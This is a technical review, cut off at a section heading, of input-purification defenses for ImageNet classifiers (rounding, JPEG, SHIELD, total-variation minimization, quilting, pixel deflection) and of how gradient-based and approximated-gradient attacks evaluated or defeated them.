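# Input purification defenses on ImageNet and the approximated-gradient attacks that broke them

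## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning the input

Input purification is meant to protect an image classifier against tampering. A cleaning step slightly alters each image before the classifier runs, by rounding its pixel values, compressing it or smoothing it, to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups proposed cleaning steps for classifiers of ordinary photographs and reported that the classifiers kept much of their accuracy under attack. Other researchers then attacked the cleaning step and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

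The photographs came from ImageNet, the standard large benchmark for image classification. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) gives its size as 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images, each in one of 1,000 classes. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is correct. ResNet-50, which scores about 76%, and Inception v3, which scores about 78%, both appear repeatedly in this report. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, and an attacker can adjust every one of them.

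An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a classifier get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and co-workers found in 2013 that such images exist for the best neural networks of the day. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recall that people could not tell the altered ImageNet images from the originals, and that the same altered image often fooled other classifiers with a different design or different training data. They also made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, change its answer with a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

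Random noise of that size has almost no effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that adversarial images fool classifiers far more often than noisy ones do, even when the noise is much larger. To see why the direction of the change matters so much, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. With n around 150,000, that can be a large change even when ε is small, whereas random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out.

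(Goodfellow and his co-authors went further and argued that real networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. That part is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which normal images and their adversarial versions lay on different linear pieces of the network, with more bending along the attack direction than along a random one. Nothing below depends on who is right.)

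### Following the gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, written L(f(x), y), which is small when the classifier f gives the right label y a high probability for the image x. A gradient attack instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the routine that computes derivatives during training, also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. Together, these derivatives form the gradient, ∇ₓL. Where an entry is positive, slightly increasing the corresponding input value raises the loss.

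The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It moves every value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

On ImageNet this single step gave Kurakin and colleagues error rates of 63% to 69%. The trouble with one big step is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the current image, and by the end of the step it is out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

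xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowance. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the allowance. FGSM is the special case that takes a single step of size ε from the original image. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label in the loss and steps down the gradient instead of up. One such iterative attack, aimed at the class the network rated least likely, fooled Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time.

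Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from small images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (ten kinds of object), so applying the conjecture to ImageNet is an extrapolation, though PGD became the standard attack there too.

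Many of the first tests of input purification defenses use two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat near the image, steps toward it, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini–Wagner searches for an image that minimizes the squared size of the change plus a penalty that shrinks as a wrong class's score overtakes the right class's score.

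It also matters whether the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen in advance (a targeted attack). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses targeted attacks on ImageNet, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is not a very interesting error. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Guo and co-authors tested only untargeted attacks.

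### How large is a small change?

The papers on purification use three measures, and their numbers look alike enough to mislead.

The pixel bound, ε, is the most that any single value may change (the L∞ distance). Values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4 allows a change of up to four levels in either direction. Papers that rescale the values to between 0 and 1 write the same bound as 4/255, or about 0.016. The common figure 0.031 is about 8/255.

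Normalized L2 dissimilarity, the measure of Guo and colleagues, is the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the image, averaged over the test images:

‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Root-mean-square distortion is the square root of the average squared change in an image's values. Dividing it by the root-mean-square value of the original image gives the normalized dissimilarity. For an image whose root-mean-square value is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the normalized dissimilarity is therefore twice the root-mean-square distortion. Changing every value in such an image by exactly 4/255 gives a root-mean-square distortion of 0.016 and a normalized dissimilarity of 0.031.

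That conversion holds only if the change is spread evenly, and an attacker with a Euclidean budget doesn't have to spread it. On a 224-by-224 image, a root-mean-square budget of 0.005 is more than enough to turn one pixel from black to white. A pixel bound of 4/255 forbids that change but permits a larger total change if every value moves.

The perturbation budgets in these papers are not directly comparable. Guo and co-authors compare defenses at a normalized dissimilarity of 0.06. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, use pixel bounds of 4 and 16. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, use a normalized root-mean-square budget of 0.02 to 0.04. They complain that differing norms and magnitudes make it hard to balance attacks across papers.

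Errors and reused symbols make the attack budgets harder to compare. The ε that Guo and co-authors quote for their iterative attack is the size of one step, so their pairing of ε = 0.03 with a dissimilarity of 0.075 does not describe an attack with a pixel bound of 0.03. Athalye and colleagues report their budget against the same defenses as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the results table, alongside a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01. Only 0.005 can be right, because an image's root-mean-square value cannot exceed 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the normalized dissimilarity cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square change.

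### What the attacker knows

A defense's score depends at least as much on what the attacker knows as on the budget.

| Attacker | Has the classifier's weights | Knows the cleaning step |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Yes | No; computes the attack on the undefended classifier |
| Gray-box | Yes, even if the defender retrained them on cleaned images | No |
| Black-box | No | Varies from paper to paper |
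| White-box | Yes | Yes, apart from the random draws at test time |

The oblivious attacker, who is unaware of the defense, comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which also uses the name "zero-knowledge adversary". This is the weakest attacker Carlini and Wagner consider, and they meant it as a minimum test that any defense should pass easily.

"Gray-box" here has the meaning that Guo and colleagues gave it. In their first experiment, the gray-box attacker has an ordinary ResNet-50 and does not know the image will be cleaned, so this attacker is also oblivious. In a later experiment, the attacker has a network that the defenders retrained on cleaned images and computes the attack on that network, still without the cleaning step.

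Black-box attackers rely on transfer, building adversarial images against a substitute model in the hope that the images will also fool the real one. Definitions differ on what else these attackers know. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) assumes that they have no information about the model and cannot query it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) points out that a black-box attacker may well know which defense is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

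Papers on these defenses use "white-box" inconsistently. Liao and co-authors report "white-box" results but acknowledge in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call those attacks oblivious. Prakash and co-authors describe their attacks as white-box because the attacker sees the classifier's weights, but in a later comparison table they call the attacks black-box because the attacker does not know about the defense. From here on, a white-box attacker is one who knows both the classifier and the cleaning step. If the cleaning step is random, the attacker knows the probability distribution but not the random values drawn from it.

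An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense after its makers have fully specified it. Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the attacker's effort, not on the knowledge described in the table. Someone with all of the defense's weights and code can still run a standard attack that fails at the cleaning step. Researchers disagreed about which of these attackers a defense has to withstand, and much of the later argument depends on that question.

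### Why cleaning appealed in 2017

The main alternative was adversarial training, in which the defender generates attack images throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The defender looks for weights that minimize the average loss after the attacker has maximized it within the allowance. On small images this worked about as well as any other defense. The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10 against the strongest attacks the team tried.

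Adversarial training was harder to do on ImageNet. Each attack step requires a full round of backpropagation, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as Kannan and colleagues explain. In early 2018 they trained on PGD images at ImageNet scale, which by their account no one had done before. The training took about six days on 53 machines, each with one high-end graphics card.

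In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines to train Inception v3 on one-step attack images. The resulting network scored 73.9% against one-step attacks with ε = 16, but only 1.5% against an iterative attack of the same size, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Training on iterative attack images instead took more computation and brought them no benefit. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes the earlier attempts at ImageNet scale as unsuccessful and proposes a variant that trains on images made against other, pre-trained models. This variant became the baseline for the purification papers.

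Compared with that, a cleaning step seemed to need little training. The method of Prakash and colleagues leaves the classifier untouched and has three settings to tune. Liao and colleagues did have to train a denoising network, but they used 210,000 attack images made from 30,000 originals, for fewer than 30 passes. They compared this with ensemble adversarial training, which used 1.2 million images and about 200 passes. By that count, the denoiser processed at most 6.3 million images in training, while ensemble adversarial training processed about 240 million. Not every cleaning method saved this much training, since Guo and co-authors got much better results when they retrained the ImageNet classifier on cleaned images.

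The idea also seemed plausible. An attacker adds a perturbation to the image, so a defense could try to remove it, and Liao and co-authors call denoising "a natural idea". Classifiers tolerate a good deal of ordinary noise, while an adversarial pattern depends on many small changes lining up with the network's weights. A transformation that scrambles the pattern might therefore defeat the attack with little loss of accuracy. Because the cleaning step does not depend on a particular attack, researchers could hope it would work against attacks nobody had trained for.

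### The chain rule and the staircase

Write g for the cleaning step. The defended classifier is then f(g(x)): clean the image, then classify the result. An attacker who wants to run FGSM or PGD on this whole system needs the gradient of its loss with respect to the original image x, and the chain rule supplies it. With z = g(x) for the cleaned image,

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y)

The first factor, J_g, is the Jacobian of the cleaning step g, which gives how much each cleaned value changes when each original value changes a little. The second is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the cleaned image. If g is smooth, backpropagation computes both factors, so the defense does not stop an attacker from getting the gradient. Prakash and co-authors warn that attackers defeat differentiable cleaning steps by "differentiating through them". Guo and co-authors reject the median filter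 for the same reason, and say that g should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and possibly random.

Defenders wanted a purification step g with no useful gradient, and rounding is an example. Suppose g reduces each pixel value to 3 bits by rounding it to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, which are about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. Pixel values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 109. The graph of g is a staircase with seven jumps, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

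If the purification step has a zero Jacobian, the chain rule gives a zero gradient for the whole system, whatever the classifier's own gradient is. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD stays at its starting point, and if that point was chosen at random, the result is the original image plus a little random noise, which has little effect on the classifier. Both attacks fail on nearly every image that the classifier gets right, so the defense appears to work.

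The function g can have zero slope at a pixel value and still jump nearby. One jump is at about 91, so raising a pixel value from 90 to 92 changes the cleaned value from 73 to 109. An attacker who may change each value by up to 4 can reach a jump from about 22% of the scale, and each jump moves the cleaned value by 36, nine times the allowed change. A zero derivative does not rule out a combination of jumps that produces a wrong label, and ordinary PGD cannot determine whether one exists. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defense's design makes useless in this way. Their method for getting past a staircase function, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces the zero slope with a usable one.

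The trained denoiser of Liao and co-authors is a neural network that Athalye and Carlini describe as "differentiable" and "non-randomized". A white-box attacker can therefore compute its Jacobian by backpropagation, as with any other network, and use the chain rule exactly as written above.

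## Bit-depth reduction, JPEG and total-variation minimization in their first tests

Researchers first tried bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values, because they expected it to remove small changes to an image. Rounding also leaves an attacker with no useful gradient. Guo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet alongside JPEG compression, total-variation minimization, image quilting, and cropping with rescaling. Each of the five methods corrected some of the labels that an attack had changed. The number corrected depended most on which network the attacker had access to, but also on the attack and on whether the defenders had retrained the classifier.

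### Rounding pixel values

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the recipe for bit-depth reduction. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping i bits means

g(x) = round( (2ⁱ − 1) · x ) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Guo and co-authors kept 3 bits, which gives the eight levels of the earlier example and moves each pixel value by at most a fourteenth of the scale, or about 18 out of 255.

This rounding usually removes a small change to one pixel, but the attack can still survive. With 4-bit rounding, the levels are 17 apart. If an image's values are spread evenly over the scale and an attacker raises each one by 1, sixteen values in seventeen round to the same level as before. The seventeenth jumps by 17, so the average rise is still 1. If a classifier behaved like a weighted sum of its inputs, its output would still shift by roughly the amount the attacker intended.

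For one family of attacks, the ImageNet results of Xu and colleagues look much like those for a weighted sum, although real classifiers are not weighted sums. They used MobileNet, a small network that scored 69.7% on ordinary images and 68.0% after the images were rounded to 4 bits. They then attacked 100 images that the network had classified correctly, using attacks that did not take the rounding into account. Against an iterative sign attack that changed each value by about 1/255, rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 4%. Against FGSM, with changes of about 2/255, rounding raised accuracy from 1% to 5%.

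Rounding did far better against the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimizes Euclidean distance. Accuracy rose from 10% to 84% for one choice of target label and from 3% to 82% for another. This is probably because the attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images sit just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can move them back. FGSM uses the largest change it is allowed even when a smaller one would work, and the iterative version keeps altering the image after the label has changed. This difference affects nearly every result in this section. A defense can look excellent against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner because those attacks, in their standard form, don't move images past the boundary by any margin.

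Xu and colleagues proposed using rounding in a detector, not as a defense on its own. The detector classifies the image with and without rounding (or smoothing) and raises an alarm if the two answers differ too much. They point out that an attacker could defeat 1-bit rounding alone by submitting an image with every value at 0.49 or 0.51. People would see plain gray, but the rounded image could be any black-and-white picture the attacker liked. Rounding had also already failed a harder test on small images. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) fooled a classifier protected by 3-bit rounding on every CIFAR10 image they tried, using an attack that checked its candidates after rounding.

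### JPEG compression

JPEG rounds as well, but it rounds patterns where bit-depth reduction rounds pixels. The encoder first converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two color channels. It usually shrinks the color channels, because people see fine detail mainly in brightness. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and rewrites the 64 values s(x, y) of a block as weights on 64 wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform:

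S(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 at zero and 1 elsewhere. S(0, 0) is proportional to the block's average, and larger u and v correspond to finer ripples. The encoder divides each weight by an entry Q(u, v) in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies it back and reverses the transform, so each weight ends up as

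S′(u, v) = Q(u, v) · round( S(u, v) / Q(u, v) )

*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) points out that this rounding is the only stage, apart from the color conversion, that discards information. The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales the table, and Guo and co-authors used 75. In most software's tables, the brightness step at that quality is 8 for the block average and about 50 for the finest ripple.

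In most photographs, JPEG's weights on fine ripples are close to zero, the middle of the interval that rounds to zero, so rounding removes a small added ripple. The pixel values in the earlier calculation were spread evenly across each interval, so some lay close enough to an edge for a small change to alter how they rounded. JPEG should therefore remove the fine-grained part of a small perturbation better than pixel rounding does, until the perturbation is large enough to push the weights out of the interval around zero.

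Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found roughly that pattern, although their reasoning was geometric. ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, so they occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. An adversarial change probably moves an image out of that part, and compressing it again might move it back. They attacked OverFeat, an older ImageNet network, with FGSM at three strengths and then compressed the resulting images at quality 75.

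| FGSM strength (ε, in 1/255) | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | not listed |
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression recovered 25 of the 35 points lost to the attack at ε = 1, but only 8 of 49 at ε = 10. A rough estimate based on JPEG's rounding steps is consistent with these results. FGSM changes all 64 values in a block by ε, and if that change divides evenly among the 64 patterns, each weight moves by about ε. At quality 75, a change of 1 is less than half of even the smallest step, so rounding tends to remove it, while a change of 10 is more than half a step for many of the coarser patterns and survives in those.

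Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether other noise of the same size would work as well as JPEG compression. They took the change that compression had made to each attacked image, shuffled its entries at random, and added the result to the attacked image. Accuracy at ε = 1 fell to 7%, below the 23% for untreated attacked images, so the direction of the JPEG change matters. Their table has no figure for shuffled noise on unattacked images, so some of that drop may come from the noise itself. They concluded that JPEG is "far from a solution", because even their largest perturbations were barely visible, and said that they did not yet understand why it reversed the small ones.

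Lowering JPEG quality helps against larger perturbations, up to a point. Aydemir and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with an iterative attack at ε = 15, which reduced its accuracy on 1,000 images to 1.6%. Light JPEG compression raised accuracy to 3.1%, and successively heavier settings raised it to 22.9% and 45.2%. Accuracy fell to 39.3% at the heaviest of the four settings, presumably because the compression had begun to degrade the image itself. They also tried JPEG2000, which doesn't divide the image into small blocks and so leaves no visible block edges. At the strongest compression their tools allowed, accuracy was 51.1% with JPEG2000 and 22.9% with ordinary JPEG. In every case, they computed the attack without accounting for the compression.

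### SHIELD

The obvious way to help a classifier handle images degraded by purification is to train it on them. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) did this in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, using CIFAR10 and German traffic signs, and called it "vaccinating" the network. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to ImageNet and added randomness.

SHIELD cleans an image by dividing it into 8-by-8 blocks and compressing each one at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four copies of ResNet-50 v2, each retrained on images at a different one of those qualities, then classify the image by majority vote. The random draw was meant to make the cleaning step harder for an attacker to estimate. Compressing a block at lower quality would remove more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

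Das and colleagues ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are some of their accuracies, in percent:

| Defense | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
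| Total-variation denoising, weight 30 | 72.82 | 72.34 | 72.37 | 60.70 | 48.18 |
| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 71.88 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

The paper's headline claim is that compression eliminates "up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of gray-box attacks". Both figures are shares of the accuracy lost to DeepFool that compression restored. DeepFool lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 65.81 points. SHIELD restored 62.10 of them, or 94%, and plain JPEG at quality 100 restored 64.63, or 98%. The higher figure therefore comes from the mildest compression available, not from SHIELD. It mostly shows how fragile the DeepFool images were, since their perturbations had an average size of 0.0020, compared with 0.0533 for iterative FGSM. SHIELD recovered 85% of the accuracy lost to iterative FGSM and 71% of that lost to FGSM. These were still its best results relative to the other defenses in the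 comparison, none of which did as well against either attack.

The cleaning was also fast. Plain JPEG took at most 107 seconds for all 50,000 images, at least 22 times faster than total-variation denoising, and SHIELD took about 150 seconds. An earlier version of SHIELD, which used three fixed JPEG qualities without retraining or random blocks, came 16th out of more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition on defending against adversarial attacks.

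Two problems weaken the result. First, the attacker did not know about the compression and, for the vaccinated networks, did not have the retrained weights either. Second, SHIELD's evaluation code cropped every test image to its center, a step normally used only in training, and the attacks did not account for the cropping. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) reported this a year later. Cornelius noticed the problem because his adversarial images failed against the public code but worked against another implementation with the same settings. Further experiments showed that the cropping contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. The 2019 paper, which shares five of SHIELD's eight authors, also reports that accuracy fell to 1.7% once the attacker knew the whole defense.

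### Rebuilding an image from half of its values

Total-variation minimization changes an image much more than light compression does. Guo and co-authors call it "total variance minimization", but the quantity it minimizes is total variation, a measure used in image denoising of how much neighboring parts of an image differ. The method discards a random part of the image and then looks for the smoothest image that agrees with the rest.

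The first stage draws a random number X(i, j, k), either 0 or 1, for every row i, column j and color channel k. The dropout probability is 0.5, so about half of the values survive. In the second stage a solver finds the image z that minimizes

‖(1 − X) ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where x is the incoming image, ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, and λ is 0.03. The total variation adds up the differences between neighboring rows and between neighboring columns:

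TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i, :, k) − z(i−1, :, k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:, j, k) − z(:, j−1, k)‖₂ ]

A colon stands for a whole row or column, so each term is the Euclidean length of the difference between two adjacent lines of the image. The first part of the objective penalizes z for departing from the surviving values, and the second penalizes roughness. If λ were zero, z would copy the surviving values exactly and could be anything elsewhere, while a very large λ would make z flat. The objective is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and Guo and co-authors used a specialized algorithm, split Bregman, to minimize it quickly.

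The formula contains a small error. Guo and co-authors say in the text that they keep a value when X = 1, but the formula uses the mask 1 − X, which is 1 only where X = 0, so it compares z with the values the method was supposed to discard. This doesn't affect the defense at a dropout probability of 0.5, because X and 1 − X then have the same distribution. At any other probability, it would swap the fraction kept with the fraction dropped.

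Guo and co-authors expected total-variation minimization to work because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". FGSM's perturbations are small but not localized. The attack changes nearly every value in the image, so half of its changes remain after the dropout and have to be removed by the smoothing. In their example, the smoothing works best in flat areas. It almost eliminates the perturbation in the background, but in textured areas it also changes the image itself. Guo and co-authors expected these changes to the image to do little harm, since no attacker had designed them.

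Image quilting goes further and discards every incoming pixel value. Guo and co-authors cut a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from ImageNet training images. For each part of the incoming image, the method finds the most similar patches, pastes one in, and chooses seams that hide the joins. The result contains only pixels that no attacker has touched, although the attacker still influences which patches the method picks. The method always used the most similar patch in the first two experiments and picked at random among the ten most similar in the later ones.

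Cropping, the simplest of the five defenses, takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from the 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions.

### Five cleaning steps against four attacks

Guo and co-authors attacked ResNet-50 with FGSM, its iterative version (ten steps), DeepFool (five steps) and Carlini–Wagner. To compare the attacks at equal strength, they enlarged the DeepFool steps and multiplied the finished Carlini–Wagner perturbations until the images reached a chosen normalized L2 dissimilarity. Das and colleagues declined to do this, saying it violates what those attacks optimize. Their objection is reasonable as a point about the attacks, but scaling tests a defense better because the images no longer sit right at the decision boundary. The difference in scaling also makes the DeepFool scores in the two papers barely comparable. Guo and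 co-authors used a dissimilarity of 0.06 in their main comparisons, about thirty times the size that Das and colleagues list.

The first experiment added the cleaning step at test time without retraining the classifier. Averaging over crops gave the right answer for 40% to 60% of attacked images, against a ceiling of 76%, while total-variation minimization and quilting managed 30% to 40%. Quilting lost hardly any accuracy as the attack grew stronger, but it considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Cropping's better results suggest that a perturbation's effect depends on its exact position and scale, which makes it more likely that the forgotten crop in SHIELD's code affected its results. Guo and co-authors also raise a simpler possible explanation, that ResNet-50 was trained on random crops but not on quilted images.

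They therefore retrained ResNet-50 separately on images from four of the cleaning steps (its original training already included crops) and tested the new networks on the same attacked images as before. Every cleaning step worked much better. They report that quilting defended against 80% to 90% of all four attacks even at a dissimilarity close to 0.08. Those figures are too high to be top-1 accuracy, since the network classifies only 76% of clean images correctly, but they roughly match accuracy under attack divided by that 76%. In a related experiment at a dissimilarity of 0.06, a ResNet-50 with quilting classified 64% to 66% of attacked images correctly, which gives 84% to 87% after the division.

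Combining the methods raised accuracy slightly further. One combination gave half the weight to the quilting prediction and split the other half among the predictions from ten total-variation reconstructions, each made with a new random mask. With cropping added and Inception-v4 as the classifier, accuracy was 75.1% on clean images and between 70.4% and 71.5% under the four attacks.

These figures, the best in the paper, come from tests against its weakest attacker. The images had fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. They then went through a cleaning step the attacker did not know about and into a network with different weights and, in the last case, a different design. The attack could still have succeeded without targeting any of these three changes, so the scores are informative. They measure how poorly images made to fool one network transfer to another system.

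In the next experiment, the attacker had access to the retrained networks but still not to the cleaning step. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were now weak defenses against all four attacks. Cropping, total-variation minimization and quilting worked better, and the networks classified up to 50% of attacked images correctly. Guo and co-authors once call this setting "white-box", although it was gray-box like the first.

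Light JPEG compression and 3-bit rounding change an image only slightly, so a network trained on their output treats cleaned and uncleaned images in much the same way. An attack computed on that network without any cleaning is therefore nearly equivalent to an attack on the full defense. Retraining had made these two defenses look effective against adversarial images made for a different network, but most of that benefit disappeared once the attacker had access to the retrained network.

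### The comparison with ensemble adversarial training

In their last experiment, Guo and co-authors compared three of their retrained networks with one that others had trained by ensemble adversarial training. The attacks had an average dissimilarity of 0.06, and the figures are top-1 accuracies in percent.

| Defense | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
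| Cropping | 65.41 | 41.06 | 44.92 | 43.89 | 49.52 |
| Total-variation minimization | 66.29 | 48.41 | 44.69 | 40.99 | 31.37 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 30.51 | 34.54 | 33.22 | 39.55 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 22.23 | 1.84 | 5.07 | 69.15 |

Against DeepFool, total-variation minimization kept 44.69% and the adversarially trained network 1.84%. Using cropping, total-variation minimization and quilting together raised the first figure to 51.51%. Adversarial training won only on ordinary images and on FGSM, the attack it had trained on. (Which network this was is unclear. The text describes an Inception-ResNet-v2, and the caption of the results names an Inception-v4.)

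The adversarially trained network faced a different attacker from the other three. It has no cleaning step to hide, so an attacker who has its weights has the entire defense, and its 1.84% is a white-box score. The 44.69% is a gray-box score, from an attacker who lacked half of the system. Guo and co-authors acknowledge this difference and add that their own methods were also at a disadvantage, because they assumed nothing about the attacks in advance. Both points are true, but the second does not offset the first. A cleaning step can spoil an attack just because the attacker did not account for it. The experiment could not separate how much of the 43-point gap came from this effect and how much came from real robustness.

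FGSM, the crudest of the four attacks in the table, did the most harm to total-variation minimization. It cut accuracy to 31.37%, while the more elaborate Carlini–Wagner attack left 48.41%. That order would be surprising if the attacks had been optimized against the full defense. It makes more sense if the more elaborate attacks tuned their images closely to a network without the cleaning step, and the smoothing then undid the tuning.

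### The argument for steps that are hard to differentiate

Guo and co-authors drew the general lesson, plausible in theory, that a cleaning step can deny an attacker the gradient if it is hard enough to differentiate. Adversarial training, by contrast, produces a differentiable network, so an attacker can always run the standard attacks on it. The defense then depends on whether training covered what those attacks find. Quilting chooses a patch from a collection, a discrete choice with no gradient, and its search for seams makes it hard to substitute a smooth approximation. Total-variation minimization returns the solution of an optimization problem that changes with every random mask.

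Randomness adds a second obstacle, because the attacker has to find a single perturbation that works for the whole distribution of cleaned images instead of changing the prediction for just one. Guo and co-authors regard this as harder. With 150,528 values in an image, there are 2^150,528 possible dropout masks. Neither obstacle depends on how a particular attack works, so a defense of this kind should also work against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

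They meant the argument to cover informed adversaries, and they describe the ideal cleaning step as one that makes the attack difficult even for an adversary who knows both the classifier and the transformation. They also fault earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. They infer that randomness is "particularly crucial" from the gray-box results, where the deterministic methods (rounding and JPEG) did poorly and the random ones did better.

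The inference doesn't hold, because the gray-box attacker never ran the cleaning step. It took gradients from an ordinary differentiable network, so it never had to deal with a missing gradient or an unpredictable mask. The difficulty of differentiating total-variation minimization or guessing its random draws therefore didn't protect it in that experiment. A simpler explanation that fits the same results is that the three random methods also alter the picture the most, so attacks computed without them transfer worst. Quilting had already done very well without randomness in the retraining experiment, where it always took the nearest patch.

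There are also reasons to doubt the two obstacles themselves. A function that is hard to differentiate can still have a slope. When a surviving pixel changes slightly, the smoothest consistent image will generally change slightly too, unlike the output of a step function. The random masks must also produce images similar enough that the classifier gives the same answer for most of them, or the defense would fail on ordinary photographs. An attacker can try to exploit that similarity.

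Neither doubt refutes the defenses without an attack that confirms it, and the early tests include no such attack on ImageNet. Dziugaite and colleagues, Das and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all computed their perturbations without accounting for the cleaning step. Their scores are sound evidence of accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the image will be cleaned. For an attacker who does know, the scores give only an upper limit on accuracy, because that attacker can always use the same attack. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed to get around their transformations to future work. Within months, Athalye and colleagues carried out such attacks and reduced accuracy to 0%.

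## Pixel deflection in its first tests

Pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces at most a hundred pixels and then lightly smooths the result, whereas total-variation minimization and quilting rebuild the entire image. The classifier needs no retraining and loses almost no accuracy on ordinary images. In the first tests, the method restored accuracy on attacked images to between 82% and 98%, depending on the attack.

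### Replacing a hundred pixels

The algorithm picks a pixel at random, picks another at random from a small square around it, and copies the neighbor's color over the first pixel. It then repeats this elsewhere in the image. Prakash and colleagues settled on 100 repetitions and a square reaching 10 pixels in each direction.

In an image of 299 by 299 pixels, 100 pixels are about 0.1% of the total. Prakash and colleagues say that replacing even ten times as many does not change the label of a clean image. But in their own results, going from 100 deflections to 1,000 lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.1% to 94.7%.

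The replacement color matters a good deal. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 87.5% with a random neighbor's color, 72.3% with the average color in the square, and about 64% with the minimum or maximum.

The replacement is a much smaller obstacle than rounding, although Athalye and Carlini describe it as non-differentiable. Once the random choices are fixed, every output pixel is a copy of some input pixel, and about 99.9% are copies of the pixel in the same position. If an attacker slightly brightens one of those input pixels, the matching output pixel brightens by the same amount. The slope is therefore nonzero, unlike on the staircase that rounding produces. The attacker still cannot know in advance which pixels the algorithm will replace.

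### Keeping deflections away from the object

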